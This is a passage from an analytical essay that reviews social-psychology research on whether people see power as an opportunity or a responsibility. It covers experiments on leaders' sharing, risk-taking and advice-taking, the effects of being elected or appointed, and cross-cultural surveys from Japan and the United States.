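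The other two orientations provide a partial answer. Torelli and Shavitt linked the personalized view to vertical individualism specifically, which suggests that it requires both individualism and acceptance of rank. If individualism alone produced it, the carpenter should hold it too, and if acceptance of rank alone did, so should the eldest son. By the same reasoning, the socialized view would require both collectivism and a preference for equality.

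This answer works better for individualists than for collectivists. In *Power and Loneliness*, horizontal and vertical collectivism correlated at 0.53, while the two kinds of individualism correlated at 0.24. People who care about their co-workers also tend to believe in sacrifice for the family, so it takes a lot of participants to show that the first attitude matters and the second doesn't. Finding a statistically significant link for one but not the other isn't enough, because the two links might still be about the same size.

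Oyserman also objected that the measures ignore whether people have power. A general and a private who both believe in rank would get similar scores, though rank means something very different for each. There is now some evidence that position matters, including the Hong Kong managers' reactions to powerful counterparts. In *Power shapes power construal*, putting people in a powerful condition changed how they described power. In *Power and Loneliness*, people who felt more powerful also scored higher on horizontal collectivism (a correlation of 0.27), but not on vertical individualism (−0.03). Caring about others may help people gain influence, or feeling secure in their influence may make people talk more generously. If the second is true, some of what looks like a cultural outlook may come from people's current circumstances.

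As a remedy, Oyserman proposed experiments that vary power, equality and individualism separately. She thinks that people everywhere are familiar with both hierarchy and equality, and that societies differ mainly in how often everyday situations bring each to mind. If so, an American who has just been thinking about equality should respond to power much as a Brazilian would. She suggested, for example, having people unscramble sentences about power or equality before the main task. She also wanted researchers to check whether existing prompts for individualism and collectivism accidentally bring power to mind.

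Torelli and Shavitt's 2011 studies varied whether people were thinking about power, but measured their cultural orientation rather than varying it. Kopelman likewise assigned power but not culture. Oyserman's approach has a different problem because it relies on priming. If unscrambling sentences about equality had no effect, a researcher wouldn't know whether the theory was wrong or the prompt was too weak.

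The questionnaires may measure personality more than culture, and surveying more people in more countries wouldn't solve this problem. Within one country, a warm person will probably say both that she cares about her co-workers and that power is for helping people, even if she was raised the same way as her colder neighbour. Some people also adjust their answers to look good, and Oyserman notes that Shavitt's team found that this tendency differs across the four orientations. If horizontal collectivists are especially keen to look kind, they'll say that power is for helping others whether or not they believe it.

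## The same power described as an opportunity or as a responsibility

Researchers can randomly assign people a view of power instead of asking which one they hold. They can tell half of a group that a position is an opportunity and the other half that the same position is a responsibility. Any later difference between the halves is then unlikely to come from personality or upbringing. Most experiments of this kind come from one team of psychologists in Germany and the Netherlands, including Annika Scholl, Kai Sassenberg, Naomi Ellemers, Daan Scheepers and Frank de Wit.

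### Changing the description but not the power

*Construal of Power* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2023) includes the instructions given to participants. In one task, the participant is a team captain who settles the team's answers and divides a 25-euro bonus with a teammate. Captains are told either that they have the chance and the freedom to decide (the opportunity version) or that it's their job to take care of the decision (the responsibility version). They control the same answers and money in both versions.

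The researchers then ask participants how powerful they felt, for example whether they were in charge. If describing power as a responsibility made people feel less powerful, these experiments would only be comparing more power with less, as many earlier ones did. *The Burden of Power* (2018) reports an online experiment with 304 people in which those who played managers felt more powerful than those who played assistants (5.96 against 5.44 on a nine-point scale), but describing the role as an opportunity or as a responsibility made no significant difference. The team found the same thing in several other studies, so a loss of felt power probably doesn't explain their results, although a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the effect was zero.

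It is harder to make sure that the description changes only the meaning of power. Some of the tasks do this much better than others:

| Task | Opportunity version | Responsibility version | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team captain | You are free to decide | It's your job to decide | Fairly little |
| Investment manager | Success makes clients richer and helps your bonus | Success protects clients' pensions and satisfies your conscience | Whose money is at stake, and what you gain |
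| Organizer of a sports event | Will each measure help the event succeed? | Is each measure ethically justified? | One group thinks about ethics |
| Speech about a memory | You were independent and could pursue your goals | Somebody's well-being depended on you | One group thinks about independence, the other about a relationship |

Scholl and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the speech and now recommend a different wording. The sports task has a similar problem. Someone who has just judged the ethics of a dozen measures may treat the next person more fairly because he is still thinking about ethics, regardless of what he believes power is for.

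### Taking risks and sharing tokens

Scheepers, De Wit and colleagues (2020) used these methods to study risk-taking and selfishness in three experiments, which Scholl and colleagues describe in their review. In the first, managers wrote about either the responsibilities or the opportunities of their own position, then played a game in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earned tokens, unless the balloon burst. Those who had written about responsibilities took fewer risks in the early rounds. Since every manager wrote about one or the other, we can't tell whether thinking about responsibility made people cautious or thinking about opportunity made them bold.

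In the second experiment, students did the sports task and then played the delta game. An allocator divides some tokens with a recipient, who can accept or refuse. After a refusal, the allocator still gets a fraction of the tokens they tried to keep, and this fraction is called delta. The researchers gave some allocators high power by setting delta at 0.90 and others low power by setting it at 0. With 100 tokens, the allocator's payoffs look like this:

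| Allocator tries to keep | Recipient accepts | Recipient refuses, delta 0.90 | Recipient refuses, delta 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 81 | 0 |

An allocator who tries to keep 60 tokens and is refused loses 6 of them if delta is 0.90 and all 60 if delta is 0. A purely selfish allocator with high power should therefore try to keep nearly everything, because claiming 90 tokens leaves 81 even if the claim is refused, which is more than the 60 from a fair-looking offer that is accepted. With low power, a greedy offer could leave the allocator with nothing, so even a selfish person has a reason to be generous. Generosity is therefore better evidence of concern for fairness when the allocator has high power than when the allocator has low power.

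Powerful allocators who had judged whether the measures would help the event succeed were more selfish than both low-power allocators and powerful allocators who had judged whether the measures were ethical. Powerful students in the responsibility group also took fewer risks in the balloon game, while the type of question did not affect the risks low-power students took.

A general reminder of ethics should have affected the low-power students too, which counts against it as an explanation for these results. This objection is stronger for the balloons, where nobody could refuse anything, than for sharing. Low-power allocators already had a selfish reason to make good offers, which left less room for ethics to improve them.

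The third experiment had a larger sample and used a dictator game, in which the recipient must accept whatever the allocator gives. The researchers told some allocators that they had the "opportunity and freedom" to divide the tokens, and others that they had the "task and responsibility". The opportunity group shared less and took more risks in a gambling task. But telling people they are responsible for dividing tokens comes close to telling them to divide the tokens fairly, and participants often try to do what they think a researcher wants. The gambling result is less open to this objection because the instructions didn't cover how to gamble.

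Scheepers and colleagues' work was an unpublished manuscript when Scholl and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. Their review describes the first two samples as relatively small and gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to say how much the description of power mattered.

Some support comes from a study that didn't tell participants to think about responsibility. Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky (2006) asked people to write about a time when they had power, then gave them a scenario about risky sex. The more someone wrote about responsibilities, the less willing they were to take the risk. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may simply remember times when they were cautious.

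Actual responsibility for other people's money can have different effects. Humphrey and Renner (2011), in *The social costs of responsibility*, asked people to choose between lotteries and to play a game in which they could contribute to a shared pot. Responsibility for someone else's finances had no detectable effect on their attitude to risk, but it made them cooperate less in the game. They may have felt they should protect the person whose money they held, and so were less willing to contribute it for everyone else's benefit. A minister who feels responsible for her own region could likewise take more than that region's share of the national budget.

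In another experiment, by Scheepers, Ellemers and Sassenberg (2013), powerful people in high-status groups made safer business choices than powerful people in low-status groups, but only if they expected to answer for the group's results. Without that expectation, the difference disappeared and tended to reverse. Some behavior that looks dutiful may therefore come from fear of blame.

### Listening to advice

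De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) studied whether people's view of their power affects how much they take advice. In a field study, leaders described how they saw their power, and their subordinates rated how much the leaders took advice. Leaders who saw their power more as an opportunity took less advice, but only if they felt powerful.

The ratings came from subordinates, which helps because many leaders would like to think they listen. However, the scale ran from opportunity to responsibility, so a leader who saw a great deal of both could only choose the middle.

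Their next study was an experiment with leaders in Chile and the Netherlands, which went as follows:

1. The leaders described how their job gave them power and made three estimates, such as the cost of an expensive holiday in the Dominican Republic.
2. Some recalled a time at work when they had power and felt responsible for less powerful people. Others recalled a time when their power gave them opportunities. A control group recalled their last working day.
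3. They saw an expert's estimates and could revise their own.

The leaders who had recalled a responsibility accepted more of the expert's advice than either of the other groups did. But they had also just been thinking about other people, which might have made them more receptive regardless of how they thought about power.

The third study used the team captain task, which avoids much of this problem. The captains made estimates, and an "advisor" secretly working with the researchers gave them the correct answers. Captains who had read that their role was a responsibility took more of this advice. They thought the advice was more valuable, which helped explain why they took more of it. They were no less confident or competitive than the other captains, and they felt just as powerful.

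These are the best experiments in the programme because they include working leaders as well as students and the effect appeared with different methods. They provide little evidence about abuse, since a boss can adopt his assistant's estimate and still underpay her. But ignoring subordinates makes some abuses easier, because a boss who never listens won't hear that the night shift is unsafe.

### Do Westerners see power as an opportunity by default?

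In both of De Wit and colleagues' experiments, the control group, which read a neutral description, behaved like the opportunity group. Scholl and colleagues take this as evidence for their idea of a Western default. Perhaps people in the control group already saw power as an opportunity.

Another explanation is that describing power as a responsibility makes people in every culture more careful, while describing it as an opportunity has no effect. The control group would then match the opportunity group in every culture, whatever people took power to mean.

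To tell these explanations apart, researchers could run the captain experiment in Japan or Korea. If people there see power as a responsibility by default, the control group should behave like the responsibility group, and only the opportunity description should change behaviour. Scholl and colleagues describe no such experiment. The Chilean leaders make the claim about the West even more doubtful, because international surveys usually place Chile among the more collectivist countries. It would help to know whether the Chilean control group behaved like the Dutch one.

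Participants' ratings also suggest that the default isn't so one-sided. In *A matter of focus*, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017) asked 76 students to write about something good that had happened either to themselves or to someone they knew, then gave them the role of organizing a sports event. Those who had written about themselves rated their responsibility at 6.36 on a nine-point scale and their opportunity at 6.63. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different questions, but these students don't seem to have overlooked their responsibility.

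Psychologists' methods may also make power look more like an opportunity than it does in ordinary life. Tost suggests that power affects people in two ways. Feeling able to control what happens to others tends to make people feel responsible for them, and so more responsive to their needs. But consciously thinking about one's own power brings to mind the idea that powerful people are assertive and pursue their own ends. On Tost's account, the common laboratory task of recalling a time when one had power encourages this assertiveness and may hide the sense of responsibility.

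Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson developed this argument in *The prosocial side of power* (2019), which reports that formal authority over subordinates can make people feel socially responsible. In an earlier experiment, they found that having control over others can affect people's behaviour differently from feeling powerful. A new head nurse who spends her day arranging shifts, approving leave and dealing with complaints may rarely think "I have power", but she is constantly aware that other people depend on her.

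If Tost and Johnson are right, some of the apparent Western default could come from the experiments themselves. De Wit and colleagues first asked all the leaders, including the control group, to describe how their jobs gave them power. This can't fully explain the default, because the captains didn't start by describing their power, yet those in the control group still behaved like those in the opportunity group. Still, it suggests that people can learn what power is for from the structure of their jobs, whatever they have learned from their culture.

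### Why responsibility makes power less appealing

Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers (2012) found that people were less attracted to power when they thought of it as a responsibility than as an opportunity. Across four experiments using the sports task, they measured attraction with direct questions and a timed word-recognition task. The difference was largest among people focused on self-fulfilment.

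Scholl and colleagues explain this by saying that responsibility makes people more aware of what a powerful position demands. For example, a person who is free to choose the venue is also at fault if the roof leaks. But the sports task allows a more mundane explanation. It asked the responsibility group whether it was ethical to save money on the athletes' accommodation or to let home athletes compete first for the crowd's benefit. After a dozen such questions, people may have found the position unattractive because it seemed to involve doing questionable things.

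*The Burden of Power* tested the idea about demands more directly by measuring stress. People facing a difficult task weigh its demands against their resources, such as skill or knowledge. Psychologists call their state challenge if they think they can cope, and threat if the demands seem too great. The heart beats faster and harder in both states. In challenge, the blood vessels relax and the heart pumps more blood, whereas in threat the vessels tighten, so the extra effort moves little or no more blood than usual.

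The first experiment relied on people's own reports. Participants imagined working for an investment firm, then rated how threatened or eager they felt about the task ahead. Higher scores mean more challenge and less threat:

| Role | Opportunity version | Responsibility version |
|---|---|---|
| Manager (high power) | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Assistant (low power) | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The reversal between managers and assistants was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the difference among the managers alone was not (p = 0.075). The clearer effect was among the assistants, who felt better about the task when they read about responsibility. Perhaps responsibility makes a junior job feel important, while the manager carries the risk. On its own, this experiment is weak evidence that responsibility burdens the powerful.

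The next experiment found a similar pattern among people with power who expected to take an intelligence test, and two more measured how participants' hearts and blood vessels responded. In one of these, participants gave a speech to a webcam about a time when they had power. Those who spoke about it as a responsibility showed a weaker challenge response than those who spoke about it as an opportunity. Their bodies reacted much like those of people who spoke about being under someone else's power, even though they felt more powerful. But the speeches also differed in content, which alone could affect the heart. For example, a teacher who describes failing a struggling student tells a more upsetting story than one who describes choosing the class play.

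The last experiment is more convincing because every participant did the same estimation task as a team captain. Those whose power was described as a responsibility again showed less challenge, while the control group resembled the opportunity group. The researchers aimed for only about 25 people per group in the laboratory studies and got fewer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two heart studies did at least find effects in the same direction, and participants can't easily fake a cardiovascular response to please a researcher.

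### Who wants power when it looks like a duty

If people who see power as a duty find it less attractive, they may be less likely to seek it. Suppose most nurses in a hospital think that managing a ward is mainly a responsibility, while a few think it's mainly a chance to do things their own way. If the hospital promotes whoever applies, those few may end up running most of the wards. Similarly, nearly everyone in a culture could learn that power is a duty, and its leaders could still be people who don't see it that way.

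There is also reason to expect the opposite, because in Sassenberg and colleagues' experiments the idea of responsibility was most off-putting to people focused on self-fulfilment. If everyone in the hospital knows that ward managers work late and take the blame for mistakes, the job might lose its appeal for people who would have enjoyed it for the wrong reasons.

Both effects could happen at once. The first depends on differences between candidates, while the second depends on what the job is known to involve. I suspect enforcement matters a lot for the second, because describing a job as a burden won't deter an ambitious person who can see that the current manager leaves work early. None of the experiments followed people who were deciding whether to apply for a real job, where salary may matter far more than a description. Some people also take a job they don't want because they feel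 somebody has to.

Other people often have a say in who gets power. In *Study 5*, Scholl and Winter (2024) registered a plan to test whether a powerful person's view of power affects whether others choose that person to divide money. If people prefer leaders who seem to feel responsible, their choices could make up for the reluctance of dutiful candidates, but a candidate who can talk convincingly about duty would have the same advantage. Experiments with elected leaders suggest that being chosen may also add to a leader's sense of responsibility.

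### What people bring to power

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) studied how power affects people who already differ in how they treat others. They distinguished communally minded people, who respond to others' needs without keeping count, from exchange-minded people, who expect a fair return for what they give. In one experiment, a student sat either in a professor's chair, as a subtle reminder of power, or in a visitor's chair, and then divided tasks with another participant. In the professor's chair, communally minded students took on more of the work, while exchange-minded students left more of it for the other person.

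Scholl and colleagues cite this research as evidence that caring people act more responsibly when they gain power. It relies on priming, so the doubts about replication apply here too. If the result is sound, sitting in the same chair made some people more considerate and others less so, which is hard to explain if power affects everyone the same way.

The two groups may have had different ideas about people in general, rather than about power, and power may then have made them readier to act on those ideas. Research on cheating by Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) supports this possibility. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the research showed that power can reduce cheating when people have just had responsible thoughts about cheating, and increase it when their thoughts were irresponsible.

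This could also explain the experiments with descriptions. A captain who reads about responsibility thinks about duty, and her power may make her more confident in acting on that thought. An assistant with the same thought may not trust it enough to change what he does. If so, culture could still influence how people use power, but through everything it teaches them to care about, not only what it teaches them about power.

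Whether powerful people feel responsible also seems to depend on their attachment to a group. In a study that Scholl and colleagues describe, leaders reported how powerful they felt, how strongly they identified with their organization and how responsible they felt for others. Among leaders who identified strongly with the organization, those who felt more powerful also felt more responsible, but among those who identified weakly, leaders who felt more powerful felt less responsible and were more favourable towards misusing power for their own ends.

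This is the closest the programme comes to studying abuse, although it measured attitudes rather than conduct and covered only the misuse of power for one's own benefit. A hospital director devoted to the hospital might never steal from it, but he could bully a doctor who wants to report a fatal mistake and consider this his duty.

### From a few sentences to a culture

This evidence shows at most that a brief description can affect what people do in the next half hour. Growing up in a culture could have a stronger or weaker effect. A child may hear thousands of times that an older brother must look after the younger ones, and see relatives shame a brother who doesn't, which ought to affect the child more than a paragraph on a screen would. But people can also hear a phrase, such as a company's mission statement, so often that they stop noticing it.

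The experiments also suggest that a person's view of power shifts easily. In Scholl and colleagues' study of the sports organizers, students who had first written about a good event in someone else's life felt more responsible than those who had written about their own (6.99 against 6.36), even though the event had nothing to do with power or sport. In other studies, people who imagined being managers felt more responsible for an assistant they expected to meet in person than for one they expected to contact by phone or email.

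If a short writing exercise or the prospect of a meeting can change how responsible people feel, cultures probably don't give their members one fixed meaning of power. Culture might still work through such small prompts. Managers in a country where they eat lunch with their staff every day are reminded of who depends on them more often than managers in a country where they eat on a separate floor. This would fit Oyserman's view that societies differ mainly in what everyday situations bring to mind. If so, a manager who moved from the first country to the second might soon start to act differently, even if her beliefs about good bosses stayed the same.

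The stakes in these experiments were also low. The captains had 25 euros to divide, and the balloons were imaginary. It is easy to act responsibly when there is little to gain or lose, so we can't infer from the results whether a sense of responsibility would survive a large bribe or a serious threat to someone's position.

Subordinates are not necessarily better off under a leader who thinks mostly about responsibility. Scholl and colleagues warn that such leaders may weigh their options for too long and frustrate the people waiting for a decision. A 2023 working paper by Wroblewski, Scholl and colleagues reports in its title that leaders who see power as an opportunity have more engaged followers. Some people may prefer a boss who is excited about what the team could do to one who constantly worries about them.

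## Power seen as earned or as entrusted by others

Most of the experiments on responsibility told people what their position required of them. Gobel and colleagues instead studied people's beliefs about how they got their position. They predicted that people who see their power as entrusted to them by others would care more about others than people who see it as achieved.

### Entrusted power in Japan and the United States

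Gobel and colleagues tested this in three studies with 926 participants. The studies included surveys and experiments in Japan and the United States, according to a summary by Bettache and colleagues. People who saw their power as entrusted were more inclined to take another person's perspective and to feel what that person feels. They also showed stronger "altruistic behavioural tendencies".

Bettache and colleagues write of more altruistic behaviour among people who see power as entrusted, and more self-serving behaviour among those who see it as achieved. "A tendency to help" is safer wording than "altruistic behaviour", because it can include what people say they would do. Gobel and colleagues' main comparison is also between these two views of power, so it doesn't show whether seeing power as entrusted makes people kinder or seeing it as achieved makes them less kind.

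Bettache and colleagues report that the effects appeared in both countries, although the two views of power were not equally common in each, and they give no figures. If more Japanese than American leaders see their power as entrusted to them, this could help explain why surveys in Japan have linked high rank with concern for others. Culture would then affect how common this view is without changing its effects.

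How much this could explain depends on the missing figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Japanese managers and 40% of American managers see their power as entrusted, and that this view raises their concern for others by half a point on a seven-point scale. The countries would then differ by only a tenth of a point on average.

Who entrusted the power also matters. Bettache and colleagues' examples include power given by communities, delegated by constituents and inherited from ancestors. A landowner who feels indebted to his ancestors may think his duty is to keep the estate intact, which could make him a harsher landlord.

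### Leaders chosen by the group or by the experimenter

De Cremer and van Dijk (2008), in *Leader-Follower Effects in Resource Dilemmas*, varied who granted the power. In their main experiment, each of 66 students believed they were in a group of four that shared 90 points, worth 9 euros. The members would each take as many points as they liked, in turn, and every student believed they would go first.

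Some participants learned that the experimenter had made them leader, and others that the experimenter had made them a follower. A third group heard that the other members had unanimously chosen them as leader on the basis of personality questionnaires, although no vote had taken place.

| Role | Average points taken, out of 90 | Felt social responsibility, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed leader | 30.65 | 5.04 |
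| Elected leader | 23.57 | 5.90 |
| Follower | 23.54 | 4.72 |

Elected leaders and followers took only slightly more than an equal share of 22.5 points, while appointed leaders took about a third of the money. Scholl and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that power can promote fair sharing. But the elected leaders were no fairer than the followers, so the experiment shows only that electing leaders prevented the greed that came with appointing them.

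The psychologists De Cremer and van Dijk think that elected leaders took less than appointed ones because they felt more responsible. This doesn't explain why followers, who felt the least responsible of all, took as little as elected leaders. Perhaps the title of leader makes people feel entitled to more, and election offsets this. In *When and why leaders put themselves first* (2005), De Cremer and van Dijk found that leaders took more than followers and that feelings of entitlement could explain the difference. In *Self-benefiting in the allocation of scarce resources* (2006), they found that self-interested leaders took more than prosocial ones, so personality matters too.

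The order of the questions is another problem. Participants rated their responsibility after taking their points, so someone who had just taken a fair share may have concluded that she was a responsible person.

A further experiment tried to make appointed leaders feel responsible. While they waited to learn their role, 69 students spent three minutes describing either social responsibility or a chair. The researchers excluded seven who wrote nothing. Among those who described a chair, appointed leaders took 36.32 points and elected leaders took 24.54. Among those who described responsibility, appointed leaders took 25.13 and elected leaders took 28.36, and the difference was no longer significant.

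This suggests that appointed leaders can behave like elected ones if something reminds them of responsibility. However, the groups had only 11 to 19 people each, and the amount taken varied much more among appointed leaders who described a chair (a standard deviation of 22.5 points) than among those who described responsibility (about 5). One student who takes all 90 points instead of 25 raises the average of a group of 17 by almost four points, so a few very greedy people could have produced much of the gap. Students may also have taken the essay on responsibility as a hint about how to divide the money, as with the instructions in the dictator game.

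### Debt, blame or flattery

De Cremer and van Dijk suggest that elected leaders feel they owe something to the people who chose them. Appointed leaders didn't get their positions from the group, so they have less reason to repay the group.

Fear of blame could have the same effect. In another experiment by De Cremer and van Dijk, 95 students read about a leader who took either 15 or 22 units from a team bonus of 90. They found taking 22 less acceptable from an elected leader (3.23 on a seven-point scale) than from an appointed one (4.11). The researchers had considered that people might instead allow an elected leader a few privileges. The paper calls 15 an equal share, but the team had four members, so an equal share was 22.5. The students were criticizing a leader for taking slightly less than an equal share, probably because they had read that 22 was more than people usually take.

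If people judge elected leaders more harshly, those leaders have a selfish reason to be fair. But in the main experiment the participants decided anonymously, so the rest of the group couldn't hold them to account. They may still have cared what the experimenter thought.

The pleasure of being chosen is harder to rule out as an explanation. The elected leaders had just heard that three people unanimously preferred their personality, while the appointed leaders had not. People who feel liked may be generous because they are in a good mood or because they like the others back. De Cremer and van Dijk asked about happiness in the experiment with the chair and found no difference between elected and appointed leaders, but the elected leaders seem to have answered before they learned that the group had chosen them.

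In *Does "being chosen to lead" induce non-selfish behavior?*, Drazen and Ozbay (2019) put 120 American students into groups of two candidates and one citizen. In each round, everyone received a random number from 0 to 100 as their preferred policy. Either the citizen elected a candidate or the computer appointed one at random, and that candidate then set the policy for all three. Each person earned 100 units minus the distance between their preferred policy and the chosen one.

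For example, suppose the leader prefers 50, the citizen 30 and the losing candidate 80:

| Policy | Leader earns | Citizen earns | Losing candidate earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 45 | 95 | 85 | 65 |

A selfish leader always chooses 50. A leader who chooses 45 gives up 5 units to help the citizen, at the losing candidate's expense.

Elected leaders chose a policy other than the one they preferred 39.7% of the time, compared with 25.3% for appointed leaders. Flattery doesn't explain this difference very well, because the citizens knew only the candidates' preferred policies, so their votes weren't praise for anyone's character. Fear of the voters doesn't explain it very well either, because the groups changed every round and leaders couldn't earn a reputation or win re-election.

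Drazen and Ozbay attribute this to reciprocity, with leaders returning the favour to the person who elected them. Elected leaders tended to favour the citizen over the losing candidate, while appointed leaders showed no significant preference. The clearest cases are those where the leader's position lay between the other two, because the leader then had to choose whom to help. In these cases, elected leaders who moved from their own position went towards the citizen about three times in four, compared with about three in five for appointed leaders. Only 29 such cases involved appointed leaders, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

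A sense of debt is also hard to distinguish from gratitude, since both would lead leaders to favour the voter. The voters had given up nothing and mostly chose the candidate closer to their own position, so leaders had little kindness to be grateful for, but people can be grateful for a benefit that nobody meant as a kindness. An experiment could separate the two by letting leaders return the favour in some other way before they set the policy, which should weaken a sense of debt but might not weaken gratitude.

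Some evidence suggests that people respond this way outside politics too. Kardas, Shaw and Caruso (2018), in *How to Give Away Your Cake and Eat It Too*, found that giving up control over how to divide something prompts the other person to be generous in return. For example, if a manager lets her deputy draw up the holiday rota, the deputy may give her the week she wanted.

In *The social preferences of democratically elected decision makers*, Gaudeul and Keser compared people who made investments for others after winning a vote, after random selection or because of their ability. This is close to the contrast between entrusted and achieved power. Those who won a vote were more altruistic than the others. Gaudeul and Keser think elections can make people feel more entitled to their role, but that a democratic norm counteracts this. On this view, an elected leader shares because she thinks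 elected leaders should, not because she owes her voters, so she would treat people who voted against her just as well.

### The replication in Spain

Before Drazen and Ozbay's paper appeared, an editor of the journal had the experiment repeated with participants from Spain. This time appointed leaders were more generous than elected ones, the opposite of the original result. Drazen and Ozbay suspect that a cultural difference between the two groups of participants explains the reversal.

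Culture may explain the reversal, which would mean that how people get power affects them differently in different cultures. That would be a reason not to assume that the effect Gobel and colleagues found in Japan and the United States exists everywhere. But the result could also have reversed because one or both experiments were misleading. Drazen and Ozbay analysed 793 decisions from only 80 candidates, who each made many similar choices. To show that culture is responsible, researchers would need to find the same reversal in several American and several Spanish samples.

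### Leaders who repay only their supporters

If elected leaders do feel a debt, that feeling may not benefit everyone under their power. Drazen and Ozbay describe a field experiment by Guy Grossman with the leaders of farmer associations in Uganda. Elected leaders were more generous than appointed ones to residents who belonged to the association, but both kinds of leader were equally selfish towards residents who didn't.

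Drazen and Ozbay also ran a version of their experiment with three citizens. Elected leaders gave more to the citizens who had voted for them than to those who had abstained or voted for the opponent, and they seemed especially generous to anyone whose vote had decided the result. The same sense of debt might lead a real mayor to abuse her power, for example by mending roads only in the districts that elected her.

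Most managers get their power from above rather than from the people they manage. A factory manager may see his power as entirely entrusted to him by the owners, and feel obliged to hold down wages for them. De Cremer and van Dijk's appointed leaders also got their power from the experimenter rather than from their group, and they took the most. Seeing power as entrusted probably protects subordinates best when they are the ones who granted it.

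### When powerful people talk about duty

The research so far is about how a person's view of power changes their conduct, but having power may also change that view. *Power shapes power construal*, by Xinyue Wang, Jingyuan Liu and Hong Li, tested this with three samples totaling 895 Americans. Participants recalled either a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it, then rated statements about whether powerful people tend to pursue selfish goals or to benefit others.

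In the first study, with 261 people, those who had recalled having power agreed more with the socialized statements, that the powerful help others (5.08 on a seven-point scale), than with the personalized ones, that the powerful are selfish (4.19). Those who had recalled lacking power agreed about equally with both (4.46 and 4.52). Remembering their own power significantly increased people's agreement with the socialized statements but did not significantly reduce their agreement with the personalized ones.

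Wang and colleagues call this a "prosocial gloss". They argue that powerful people describe power generously but use it selfishly. They base this on many earlier studies that found selfish behaviour among the powerful. However, they didn't measure their own participants' behaviour, and the earlier evidence on whether power reduces helping is mixed. They recommend that future research compare what people say about power with what the same people do.

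They explain the gloss through entitlement, but they asked participants whether powerful people in general behave in entitled ways, such as claiming credit for things they didn't do, not whether participants themselves felt entitled. In the second study, those who had recalled having power agreed with this slightly less than the others did (5.34 against 5.60), and the difference statistically explained part of their kinder view of power. But someone who thinks well of powerful people will probably say both that they help others and that they don't steal credit, so the two sets of questions may have measured the same opinion.

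Participants may also have had different people in mind when they read "powerful people". Someone who had just written about being a team leader may have thought of herself, and she may have chosen a memory that showed her in a good light. Someone who had just written about lacking power may have thought of his worst boss. If so, their answers could differ even if having power didn't change what either of them believed about power in general.

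*On the Road to Power* (2025) found that people are more willing to grant power to someone who shows benevolence and integrity, so leaders also have practical reasons to talk about duty. Suppose 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere ones say that power is a duty. You would then learn almost nothing about whether a leader is sincere from hearing them say it.

Formal authority can make people feel responsible for their subordinates, so not all such talk is empty. Tost and Johnson found no such effect from merely feeling powerful. Wang and colleagues' participants only remembered having power, so we may learn little from their answers about a head nurse who has spent ten years arranging other people's shifts.

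De Cremer and van Dijk found that followers felt less responsible than elected leaders but took no more than they did, so even a sincere sense of duty is a poor guide to conduct. This matters for Gobel and colleagues' suggestion that their findings could inform the training of future leaders. Managers taught to see their power as entrusted might soon talk a great deal about trust, but their company would have to look at how they handled pay, dismissals and complaints to find out whether the training had worked.

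## High-ranking people in Japan and the United States

Many people in the experiments so far had power for half an hour or less. Someone who has run a department for twenty years has had much longer to learn what others expect of a boss, and her company may have promoted her partly because of how she treats people. The psychologist Yuri Miyamoto and her colleagues have looked for such effects in large surveys of Japanese and American adults.

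These surveys mostly measure socioeconomic status, which includes education, income, occupation and a person's sense of their place in society. Status in this sense isn't the same as power. A translator with a doctorate may supervise nobody, while a prison guard who left school at 16 decides when prisoners eat and see their families. Educated people are more likely to end up in charge of others, so the surveys provide some evidence about powerful people. But a link between socioeconomic status and kindness could come from schooling or money rather than from power over others. Two of the surveys also included questions about supervising others, and the answers to those deserve more weight.

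### Self-esteem and sympathy

Miyamoto, Yoo and colleagues (2018), in *Culture and Social Hierarchy*, first compared 1,805 Americans with 1,027 people from Tokyo, with average ages in the mid-fifties. They measured rank by combining people's education with the place they gave themselves on a ten-rung ladder representing their community. They then related rank to two sets of self-descriptions:

- **Self-orientation:** self-esteem, persistence in reaching goals, and traits such as "confident" and "dominant".
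- **Other-orientation:** sympathy for friends in trouble, traits such as "warm" and "helpful", and how far a spouse, family and friends could rely on the person for support.

Higher-ranking people were more self-oriented in both countries, to about the same degree. The standardized coefficient was 0.40, which means that someone one standard deviation higher in rank scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher in self-orientation. The countries differed on other-orientation:

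| Measure of rank | Link with other-orientation, Japan | Link with other-orientation, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Education and self-rated standing combined | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Education alone | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Self-rated standing alone | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The last row is the least informative, because a person who thinks well of herself may both place herself high on the ladder and call herself warm. Education is a better test, because thinking well of oneself isn't enough to earn a degree. The links with education run in opposite directions, although both are weak.

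Even so, educated people in Tokyo may describe themselves as considerate because others expect it of them. Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can be biased and that some of their scales, such as the sympathy questions in Japan, were unreliable.

They found some evidence closer to conduct in two other surveys, which asked people with living parents whether they had given their parents money. In Japan, 23.5% of household heads with above-median family incomes had done so in the past year, compared with 17.8% of those with lower incomes. In the United States the pattern reversed, with 23.9% of the higher-income group and 37.6% of the lower-income group giving money. A gift of money is harder to exaggerate than a warm personality. But poorer Americans may give more often because their parents need it more, and the two surveys used different samples and questions.

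The American results also depend on which people count as "others". A survey about spouses and friends would not measure donations to charity or volunteering. Miyamoto and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher-status Americans felt less responsible for their families but more responsible for their communities. In 2015, Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle analysed large surveys from several countries and found that higher-class people were generally more likely to give to charity and to volunteer.

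Miyamoto and colleagues standardized the scores within each country because people in different countries use rating scales differently. This let them test whether high-ranking Japanese describe themselves as more caring than low-ranking Japanese do, but not whether they are more caring than high-ranking Americans.

### What people want children to learn

Miyamoto and colleagues then looked at how these differences might pass from one generation to the next. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people to choose up to five of eleven qualities they consider especially important for children to learn at home. The researchers classed five of the eleven as self-oriented, including independence, hard work and self-expression, and four as other-oriented: obedience, a feeling of responsibility, unselfishness, and tolerance and respect for others.

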